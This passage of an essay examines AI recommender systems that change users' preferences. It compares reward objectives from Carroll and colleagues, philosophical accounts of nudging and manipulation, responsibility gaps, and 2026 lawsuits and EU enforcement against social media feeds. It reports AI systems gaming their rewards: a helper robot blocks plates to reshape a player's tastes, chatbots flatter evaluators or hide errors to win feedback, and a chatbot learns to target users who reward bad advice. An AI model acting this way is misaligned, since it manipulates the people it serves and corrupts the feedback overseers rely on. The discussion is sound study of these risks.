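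Where they don't agree, somebody has to choose whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and work out what the best policy would do under each. In the table, Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and Diana starts tired:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Influences both, given three or more steps | Leaves him alone |
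| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Influences both | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but her development may not change | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |
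| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | Every outlook the person could have | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |

*Real-time reward* is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it, but, as with Bob, it can reward a system for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she performs. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions can earn more reward. A robot helper could therefore block the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

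*Final reward* relies on hindsight, since people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But the system's actions determine the preferences they will judge it by. Converting Bob increases the reward even if there is only one step. For Derek, the policy that maximizes final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he gives his verdict and scores his unhappy years highly. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training chatbots on human feedback. An evaluator judges an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters her or hides its mistakes can score higher.

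*Initial reward* can give a system a reason to prevent changes in a person's outlook, even though it ignores those changes and so seems to remove any reason to cause them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his scores, the best policy under this objective keeps him one and pulls him back if he recovers. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage whatever unhealthy thoughts its user endorsed on the first day. In the cooking game, the robot would stop a player who likes plates from ever picking up an onion, in case she enjoyed it. Asking people again later may not help, because someone whose outlook the system has kept from changing will ask for more of the same.

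With *natural shifts reward*, the system uses the outlooks a person would have developed without it, so it doesn't lock in her current outlook. But it also doesn't help her develop further than she would have alone. And it fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left to himself, so his ambition still counts in favour of pushing him into poetry.

*Constrained real-time reward* permits only policies under which people develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also forbid teaching and therapy, and in most of the examples the only policy it permits is doing nothing. *Myopic reward* counts only the next step, so that the system gains nothing from long plans. It still favours clickbait and the first push towards poetry.

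*Privileged reward* works well if the designer picks the right outlook, such as that of the ordinary Bob or the energetic Diana. It is the only row of the table that can treat Bob and Diana differently, because the designer has already answered the ethical question. Even a defensible choice can turn out badly, since a system that privileges the ambitious Derek's outlook turns him into the unhappy Derek.

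The last objective is the most cautious. A policy passes its test if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one such that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. This allows a tutor whose lessons every self would welcome. It also gives each self a veto, so the tired Diana blocks the trainer, and a self with terrible values could block a change that all the others want.

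The rule can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. The assistant can frighten him into aiming for three, and because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he then drinks two. The rule allows this because each of his possible selves scores it at least as highly as inaction. But the man is now anxious and still missing his target, and he scores his situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The rule compares the options separately on each self's own scale, so it does not account for the man becoming less content overall.

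### Choosing for a changed self

Governments face a version of this problem when they *nudge* people, which means changing how options are presented without removing any. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) starts from a test proposed by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging. A nudge passes if people would afterwards judge themselves better off for it, given full information and time to think. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later found a flaw in the test. A nudge can lead to a *transformative* experience, one that changes a person's values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because it changed her.

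Their objection suggests asking people beforehand as well. Pettigrew tests that idea on two people deciding whether to adopt a child, and uses numbers for how much they value each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

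The stricter test blocks the nudge for the happy parent, who prefers a child-free life beforehand. It allows the nudge for the unhappy parent, who prefers parenthood both before and after, even though the nudge takes her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12. This is the same problem as in the case of the man with the glass of water.

Pettigrew proposes that people choose on behalf of all their selves, using a weighted average of what each one values. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth $\tfrac34 \times 128 + \tfrac14 \times 12 = 99$ to the unhappy parent, less than the 120 of staying child-free, so the nudge is rightly no longer justified. For the happy parent, parenthood is worth $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$, more than the 12 of staying child-free, so the government may nudge her to adopt.

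That second verdict is uncomfortable, because Pettigrew introduced the happy parent as someone it seems wrong to nudge. With these numbers, the nudge is permissible whenever the future self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight. If the future self is enthusiastic enough, its preferences can outweigh those of a reluctant present self, so a recommender that can produce enthusiasm can make its own nudges permissible. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, which might protect Bob, but most of the tastes a feed instils aren't abhorrent.

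The weights are also hard to find. Whether a government may nudge a worker to raise her monthly pension payment from £140 to £200 depends on how much she discounts the interests of her retired self, and many people have never decided this. Paul doubts that weights could solve the problem at all. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her view, nobody has a rational basis for a decision that will change who they are. If she is right, a company can't justify making such a decision for someone by claiming to have calculated what that person would rationally choose. But it doesn't follow that a system should keep people's preferences fixed, because that would cut them off from experiences through which values usually change.

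### What people want, and what is good for them

A simpler answer is to give people what they currently want. This spares companies from deciding what a good life is and users from having to defend a taste for quiz shows. Parfit's argument about values also supports this, since people can act only on the convictions they have. But a system that has already changed someone can satisfy the resulting preference perfectly, as it does when the converted Bob gets exactly what he asks for. The principle works best when the preference arose independently of the system that serves it, and after a year of daily use neither the user nor the company may be able to tell whether it did.

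Others would judge influence by its effect on a person's *welfare*, meaning how well their life goes for them. This explains why it is wrong for a chatbot to encourage someone to return to drugs, even if they thank it. Judging influence this way needn't require detailed knowledge of each individual. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* defends influence based on rules of thumb about good choices that apply broadly, though not to everyone. Nobody can know whether a prominent display of healthy food helps a particular customer, but it does little harm and probably helps many.

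The argument is convincing for salads because the stakes are low and people largely agree about health. It is much weaker for Derek. An assistant concerned with his welfare might talk him out of poetry to spare him the misery, but he has said that he wants to write even if it doesn't make him happy. Pettigrew distinguishes *means paternalists*, who help people reach their own goals, from *ends paternalists*, who replace those goals with better ones. An assistant that persuades Derek to give up his ambition is an ends paternalist, and a company that profits from his contentment has little right to decide which goals are better.

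### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to criticise a preference without imposing anyone else's. People have *first-order* desires, such as a desire to smoke, and *second-order* desires about which desires to have. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is, in his phrase, estranged from herself when she lights one. On this view, influence is acceptable if it moves people towards desires they endorse on reflection. Diana's trainer may then be helping her if, on reflection, she wants to want exercise.

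Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that social media feeds work against second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour. Suppose someone skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. She may want more videos like the second, have no preference between the two, or think both a waste of time. She may have hated every second, or not have been watching at all because her husband had started talking to her. The feed records the same twelve seconds in each case. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The formula also deducts points for suspected clickbait, but includes nothing about what the user would endorse.

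Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Seventy-eight percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. People who restrict themselves evidently don't endorse everything they do on their phones, but the experiment can't show which videos they would rather have skipped.

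Feeds can also help people find out what they endorse. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and songs with lesbian or bisexual themes. Casey Doyle, another philosopher, has objected that someone who lets an algorithm tell her what she feels is no longer making up her own mind. Brown replies that House treated the recommendations as a question and answered it herself. He worries more that feeds can give people misleading evidence about themselves. In one invented case, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservatives and concludes that she must be behaving like one. She then limits contact with her family, although the feed may have chosen the posts because of her district. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control their feeds and see why items were chosen, though he accepts that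 too much control could prevent discoveries like House's.

The main difficulty for Frankfurt's standard is that the preferences people endorse on reflection can also change. Brown describes a lawyer who forms a considered wish to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If one question can do that, so can a year of recommendations. After his conversion, Bob may endorse his new beliefs wholeheartedly, and may be less conflicted than he was when he had doubts. Frankfurt's standard can show that the compulsive viewer has a grievance, but it can't show this for anyone the system has won over completely.

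### Hidden influence

Bob's complaint may then concern the way he was changed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. Persuasion gives someone reasons or incentives that she can weigh. Coercion removes her acceptable options, but she knows what is happening to her. A manipulated person doesn't know she is being influenced, so she can't resist the influence or take it into account. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

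This account explains why teachers and therapists usually do nothing wrong, without requiring anyone to rank preferences. A teacher gives reasons that a pupil can question. The account also applies to the simulated chatbot that learned to pick out the few users who would reward bad advice. Brown repeats an example that Susser and his colleagues took from a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the document, the company could tell from young people's posts, pictures and other activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". An advertiser who reached a teenager at such a moment would be exploiting a weakness she didn't know she had revealed.

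*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers who claim that a technology reduces people's autonomy have to show it by experiment. Manipulation could still be objectionable for other reasons, such as that it treats people with contempt.

Secrecy is also a poor guide to how strongly something influences people. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, covert arguments moved opinions far less than a single open conversation did. And disclosure doesn't make every influence acceptable. An app could announce that it will show Bob conspiracy theories until he likes them, and he might tap "accept" without thinking. A learning system can also find a way to exploit people that its own engineers haven't noticed, so that users can't see what is happening even though nobody is hiding it.

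### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Some preferences are suspect even though nobody set out to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who had grown up severely deprived and did not complain about it. She argued that their contentment is no evidence that their situation is just. She proposed judging a society by what people are actually able to do and be, including whether they can live in good health and take part in politics.

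A feed can produce sour grapes on a small scale. If it never shows a viewer long documentaries, she may lose interest in them, and her clicks will then confirm that she doesn't want any. On Elster's and Nussbaum's view, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the feed serves her well, and the company should ask what she could still find and enjoy.

Critics of this view point out that everybody adapts. An ageing runner who comes to prefer coaching has made a sensible adjustment, and it would be insulting to tell him that the new preference isn't really his. It is better to be suspicious of the circumstances than of the person. Nobody can remove the limits set by the runner's knees, but the company decides what to leave out of the viewer's feed and could widen the selection tomorrow.

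### Harms that users can't consent to for others

All these accounts concern what a system does to one person, who might agree to it. Suppose every user of a feed understands and accepts that it shifts political opinions. People who don't use it will still live under the government that its users help elect, though they never agreed to the shift. Even a small shift could affect them. If a platform moves one voter in a hundred from one party to the other, the margin changes by two percentage points.

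When a personalised feed steers public opinion, nobody outside the company can see everything it promotes, because each reader gets a different selection. One company's ranking rule also affects millions of people at once. Newspapers and political parties try to steer opinion too, and a democracy depends on their being free to do so, but their opponents can see what they publish and answer it. The objection to the feed holds even if it tilts opinion only as a side effect of optimising for engagement, because the public still has no chance to contest it.

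A second collective harm is that people may become more alike. One person who lets an app pick popular songs gives up very little. But if a whole city does so, musicians who play in a minority style lose their audience, and a fan who never installed the app finds that the club where they played has closed. Her loss comes from many choices that were each harmless. The concern is losing ways of living that some people would have chosen. Agreement isn't always a loss, since nobody is worse off because most people now accept that smoking causes cancer.

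Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how personal assistants might affect the values of a whole population. They represent a person's values by a point $V$, her assistant's picture of them by $M$, and the values that suit current conditions by $E$. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the updates are

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t .$$

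In the model, the assistant pulls the person towards its picture of her with strength $\alpha$, she learns from the world at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, her values eventually lag behind by $\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$. If the assistant's pull is twice its rate of updating, the lag is three times as large as it would be without the pull. She may not notice, because she trusts the assistant when it matches her values, even if those values no longer suit the world.

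The full model also includes a pull towards the average values of a person's neighbours, which can erase the differences between subcultures when it is strong. This sameness comes from people influencing each other. The model doesn't show that assistants cause it, though a feed that showed everyone the same popular posts could plausibly strengthen the pull. No real people took part. The model also assumes that some set of values suits each group's conditions best, so a dissident counts as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

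### If influence is unavoidable, is it neutral?

Defenders of recommenders can reply that no user is free of influence. Something has to come first on a menu, and people tend to choose what comes first. Carroll and colleagues agree that any choice of content will influence people. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that nudges leave agency intact because people remain free to choose otherwise.

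A recommender can't avoid affecting people's tastes, but that doesn't make its influence neutral. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the top of the menu, and it is responsible for which one because it can choose the healthiest, the most profitable or the first in the alphabet. Likewise, a recommender's designer can choose not to reward it for changing tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering captures the difference between affecting tastes and being rewarded for it, since the result depends on whether a program would recommend something else if its recommendations had no effect on opinions.

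The freedom to choose otherwise is a better defence of a menu than of a ranked feed. A diner who dislikes the salad listed at the top can read further down. Users of X could switch off the ranked feed, but this did not reverse its apparent effect on their opinions, probably because they still followed accounts it had led them to. Schubert (2015) thinks that nudges in general hardly compromise autonomy but may weaken people's ability to shape themselves over time, since people who are always given a good choice get less practice in working out what they want.

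People can also arrange some of the influences on themselves, so even where influence is unavoidable, the company needn't be the one that directs it. *The citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) proposes teaching people to use the techniques of nudging on their own surroundings, for instance by changing how options are presented to them. This would let Alice decide in a calm moment what she will find in front of her when she is hungry. It wouldn't be enough by itself, since Reijula and Hertwig report that voluntary strategies for self-control have mixed results and that few people keep them up. Many people also need digital technology for work and can't put it away.

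## Who answers for long-run effects

Suppose a woman has used the clip app every night for three years. She now sleeps five hours, has stopped seeing her friends, and watches little except videos about loneliness. The engineers can show that the program learned to give her these videos without a rule they wrote. The company can point to the people who made the videos, to the other apps on her phone, and to the woman herself, who picked up the phone each night. Nobody can observe how she would have fared without the app.

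Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term *accumulative AI risk* for risk that develops through the repetition, order and feedback of many interactions. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules, yet together they can make any other view harder to consider. Unlike an accident, this kind of harm has no single moment from which an investigator can start.

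The direction of influence is also hard to determine. An assistant may have contributed to a user's isolation, or she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both. Li and colleagues describe a four-week study in which researchers assigned people different versions of a chatbot. The version made no significant difference to the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the study can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

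Switching a system off may not reveal how it changed its users. On X, turning the ranked feed off did not reverse the shift in opinion that turning it on had produced. A court that only compared users before and after a shutdown could wrongly conclude that the feed had never influenced them.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the usual grounds for holding a maker responsible for what her machine does fail when the machine learns. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it, which requires knowing roughly what would happen and being able to act on that knowledge. The maker of a conventional machine has this control because she specified its behavior, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what rule it will follow after months of use. It would therefore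 be unjust to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

He was right that makers often can't predict particular actions. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to single out the 2% of users who would reward bad advice, though nobody had told it to. But responsibility rarely depends on predicting particulars. A water company that lets its pipes corrode can't say which customers will fall ill, or when, but it is still responsible for the illness because corroded pipes cause illness of that kind. A company that rewards a program for seconds watched can predict that some viewers will watch compulsively, even if it can't predict which clips will keep which viewer awake, because the program earns the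 same reward for a compulsive second as for any other.

This reply depends on how one describes the kind of harm. A useful description names a mechanism and the people at risk. Before launch, for example, a design team could write that a reward for watch time will favour clips that keep poor sleepers awake. "Some people will be worse off" is too general, because it is true of almost any product, and nobody could have foreseen something as specific as this particular woman no longer seeing her friends in her third year.

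What a company can foresee also changes over time. The short-video platform that promoted bedtime messages had little reason to expect more late-night use. A platform that ran the same campaign after reading the results of Luo and colleagues could not claim that the increase was unforeseeable. Matthias's argument is therefore most convincing in the first weeks of a new kind of system. It weakens as the company collects evidence and leaves the system running, because leaving it running is also a decision. But a company that records only engagement may never see evidence of harm, so this reply to Matthias works only if companies also have a duty to look for it.

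Part of the gap remains because a careful team could test an early version of a recommender and find nothing wrong, as the simulations of Krueger and colleagues showed. It would be unfair to blame a team that did this and then withdrew the system at the first sign of trouble. The company could still owe its users an explanation, a repair or compensation. Many countries already make even careful manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, so a society can require compensation even where nobody deserves blame.

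### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The same happens inside a technology company. Suppose 50 teams each make a change that raises watch time by 1%. Together the changes raise it by 64%, since $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$. Each team can truthfully say that its contribution was tiny, and perhaps no manager approved a rise of 64%.

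The company set the targets, approved the tests and collected the revenue, so it can answer as a whole to the woman with the clip app and divide the blame internally. That doesn't excuse individuals who knew about the harm and hid it, but she can have a valid claim before anyone identifies them or works out which team did what.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to a harm. Suppose a teenager loses sleep whenever she spends more than 90 minutes on her phone after midnight, and one night three apps each keep her on it for 60 minutes. Without any one of the apps, she would still have spent 120 minutes on her phone and lost sleep. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. By that test, none of the three apps caused her to lose sleep, though together they plainly did. Courts use other tests partly because of cases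 like this, and asking whether each app contributed substantially gives a more sensible answer.

Li and colleagues argue that users and platforms share responsibility, because users make choices while platforms influence the options they see and the feedback they get. They add that harm can emerge even when both sides pursue apparently reasonable goals. That is a fair description, but it doesn't imply that both are equally responsible. Earlier recommendations may have helped produce a user's later choices, so those choices are weaker evidence of what she would have wanted otherwise. She also sees only her own feed, while the company can see the pattern across millions of people and change the reward for all of them.

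An adult who regrets her viewing, understands what the feed does and has a working off switch bears some responsibility for not using it, though a child bears less. Many courts can divide damages according to each side's fault, so they don't have to hold either the user or the company wholly responsible.

### Group harm and individual proof

A system can harm many people without any of them being able to prove it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed without a certain feed, and 130 do with it. Among a million users, the feed has caused 30,000 extra cases. But the chance that any one depressed user is among the extra cases is only 30 in 130, or 23%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone all 130 would lose. The feed would have to more than double the rate of depression before a user could win on statistics alone.

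The calculation assumes that the feed only adds cases. If it also worsens depression that people would have had anyway, it harms more users than the 30. If it protects some people while harming others, the overall rate may not change. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest. This doesn't prove an effect, but it shows why an average can't decide an individual claim. A plaintiff needs evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, what the feed showed her, and what happened when she stopped using it.

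Legal routes differ in how much of this they demand:

| Route | What the claimant or regulator must show | What need not be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct contributed to this person's harm, and the company could foresee harm of that kind | That the company was the only cause |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused this person's harm | That the company was careless |
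| Consumer-protection law | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | Usually, that a particular person fell ill as a result |
| Digital Services Act | The company assessed a serious risk badly or did too little to reduce it | That a particular user suffered harm |
| Antitrust law | The company's conduct harmed competition | That it changed anyone's preferences |
| Administrative law | A public decision lacked adequate reasons or legal authority | That the decision caused harm years later |

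Strict liability gives victims of slow harm only limited help. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but they still have to prove causation, which is usually harder.

### The American trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming young users by design. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) describes the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. By her account, a childhood addiction to social media had made her mental health worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

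California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so Kaley didn't have to prove that Instagram alone made her ill. Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." That works better as a reason not to treat a verdict about one person as a scientific finding about teenagers in general than as an answer to her claim.

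The verdict also doesn't settle the question that troubled Matthias, whether a company must answer for what its program learned to show. Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features that engineers had chosen deliberately, such as autoplay and endless feeds. A learned ranking policy is harder to classify, because it is part of the design but works by choosing which of other people's posts to show.

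The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. YouTube also appealed that month, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

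State governments have an easier task than Kaley because they can sue over how a company treated the public. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states to take Meta to federal trial over claims that it had broken their consumer-protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). All 29 also accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data, which a state can prove without showing that any child became ill.

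The harm was hard to price. At a pretrial hearing, the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion and Meta proposed $4 million. The judge called the first figure "unreasonable" and said the second was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360, *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). Later in August she approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and the 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

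A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear two teenagers' claims that Snapchat's addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Snap settled in early November, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already resolved such claims.

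Settlements compensate people sooner and spare them a trial, but they produce no ruling on what caused the harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid publicity and legal bills. The appeals in Kaley's case are therefore more likely than the settlements to clarify the law, though appeal courts mostly review how a trial court applied the law and don't reweigh the medical evidence.

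### Making harm foreseeable

In a 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues pair each kind of feedback with a branch of law. They match liability with behavioural feedback, in which a system changes its policy in response to results. One of their examples is a fleet of automated vehicles that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood and disrupts everyone else's journeys. The fault might lie with designers who failed to document the behaviour, with city planners who allowed the fleet despite a warning, or with managers who hid the documentation once the behaviour became foreseeable.

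They explain that courts have trouble with such cases because the usual tests of causation need information that opaque systems don't provide. One test depends on what the makers could have anticipated. Another links the harm to a particular decision by the system and requires a record of why that decision was faulty. They propose that companies record before launch what the system optimises, which alternatives they rejected and what could go wrong, then update the record as the system learns. A harm was foreseeable if it appears in the record or would appear in an honest version of it. They also mention a "sliding scale", on which a producer that makes its reasoning explicit could bear more of the liability.

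The proposal works well for establishing fault, because it shows who knew what and when. It helps much less with proving causation, since even a perfect record of the clip app's reward would not show whether the woman would have lost her friends without the app.

If a written warning makes a company liable and ignorance protects it, its lawyers may advise the engineers to investigate less. The states' case against Meta relied partly on the allegation that the company's own researchers had told it about harm. A legal duty to investigate would remove the protection of ignorance, because failing to investigate would itself be a breach.

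Some companies already hold better evidence about causes than any plaintiff could collect. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, refers to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg. According to the review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. American senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

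If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else could show how much the changes reduced exposure and, with data on users' health, whether they reduced harm. The comparison couldn't show whether the changes would have saved one particular boy, so it couldn't decide a family's lawsuit, but it could support a regulator's case about the whole population. A company that runs such a comparison can hardly claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, since the changes were meant to prevent it.

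### European duties to assess and reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to examine the effects of their recommender systems. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two most important articles. Article 34 requires these platforms to diligently assess the systemic risks of their services, including how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform can't avoid these duties by saying that its policy was learned, because they cover the recommender's effects even if no one wrote the rule that produced them.

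In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, issued several preliminary findings based on these duties. The first, in February, concerned TikTok's addictive design. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission found that continually rewarding users with new videos could put them into an "autopilot mode". It suggested that the company change the app's design. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

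In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, as Stanciuc reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue, or about $12 billion. Users could still turn the features back on, so changing the default is a milder remedy than a ban.

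The European Commission's preliminary finding of November 6 concerns TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Officials told journalists that regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

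The investigators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Martin reports that they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's safeguards didn't work. Its attempts to vary the feed failed, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. That is encouraging for regulators, because even people with access to a large recommender's learned policy may not be able to understand it.

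TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). But the company concedes part of the Commission's case in its risk report for 2025. According to Isola's description of the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing similar videos may harm well-being even when each video is acceptable. The company rates the broad risk category that includes this problem as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

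Isola's criticism of that reduction is convincing. TikTok supports the lower rating partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it removed, but the worry is about videos it permits, such as a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok doesn't specify in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by whether they work. Isola would instead measure how often, and for how long, people receive runs of recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive.

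The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill. This makes the European approach well suited to harm that develops slowly, since a regulator that waited for such proof might wait until a generation of users had grown up. It also risks action on weak evidence of harm, because twenty thousand videos can show what a feed recommends, but showing how the recommendations affect people requires evidence about those people. Because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, outside researchers can't fully judge the strength of the link to harm, though TikTok may check the evidence. Li and colleagues caution that repetition and personalisation alone don't establish harm, and that more restrictive measures need stronger evidence. By that standard, the case for working safeguards is already good, but the case for a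 complete redesign depends on evidence that the public hasn't seen.

None of these findings is final. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more. The Commission has also drawn on the TikTok investigation for its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a formula that gave engagement 99% of the weight and a child's stated wishes 1% might comply.

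### Antitrust law

Gilbert and colleagues pair antitrust law with control feedback, in which a fixed policy reacts to what it observes. They worry that a company whose system steers a whole domain, such as a city's traffic, may come to control that domain. They would have courts apply the *rule of reason*, which weighs a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits, to a system's choice of states, actions and rewards. A large enough fleet of automated vehicles might also count as a *common carrier*, which must offer everyone fair and equal access, as a railway does. Regulators could then inspect what the fleet's sensors take in and check that it includes other road users.

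These ideas suit roads better than feeds. One company's dominance on the roads would leave everyone else with few alternatives, but a small app with no market power can keep its users awake as effectively as a large one. Splitting a large platform into five might produce five companies competing harder for the same users' evenings. For decades American courts have mainly asked whether a company's conduct raised prices or lowered quality for consumers. A free app doesn't charge its users, and those whose tastes it has changed may sincerely say its quality has improved.

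Pricing programs expose a gap in antitrust law. American law prohibits price-fixing only when competitors have agreed to it. The programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated made no agreement, yet they earned most of the extra profit of a perfect cartel. Customers could therefore pay close to a cartel's price without anyone breaking that law. A claimant who can show an agreement, perhaps through shared software, must still show that it raised prices and that costs or demand did not. This can be difficult without the companies' records. The German petrol study, for example, had to infer which stations used the software.

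### Administrative law

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues link exogenous feedback, in which the surrounding world changes in response to a system, to administrative law, which governs public agencies. One of its principles is that more serious decisions require fuller reasons. They imagine software that recommends when to close and reopen businesses during a pandemic. The officials don't understand the technical choices behind the recommendation, and the vendor lacks the expertise to judge how it should be used. The officials and the vendor may therefore have handed a public decision to a system that neither can review.

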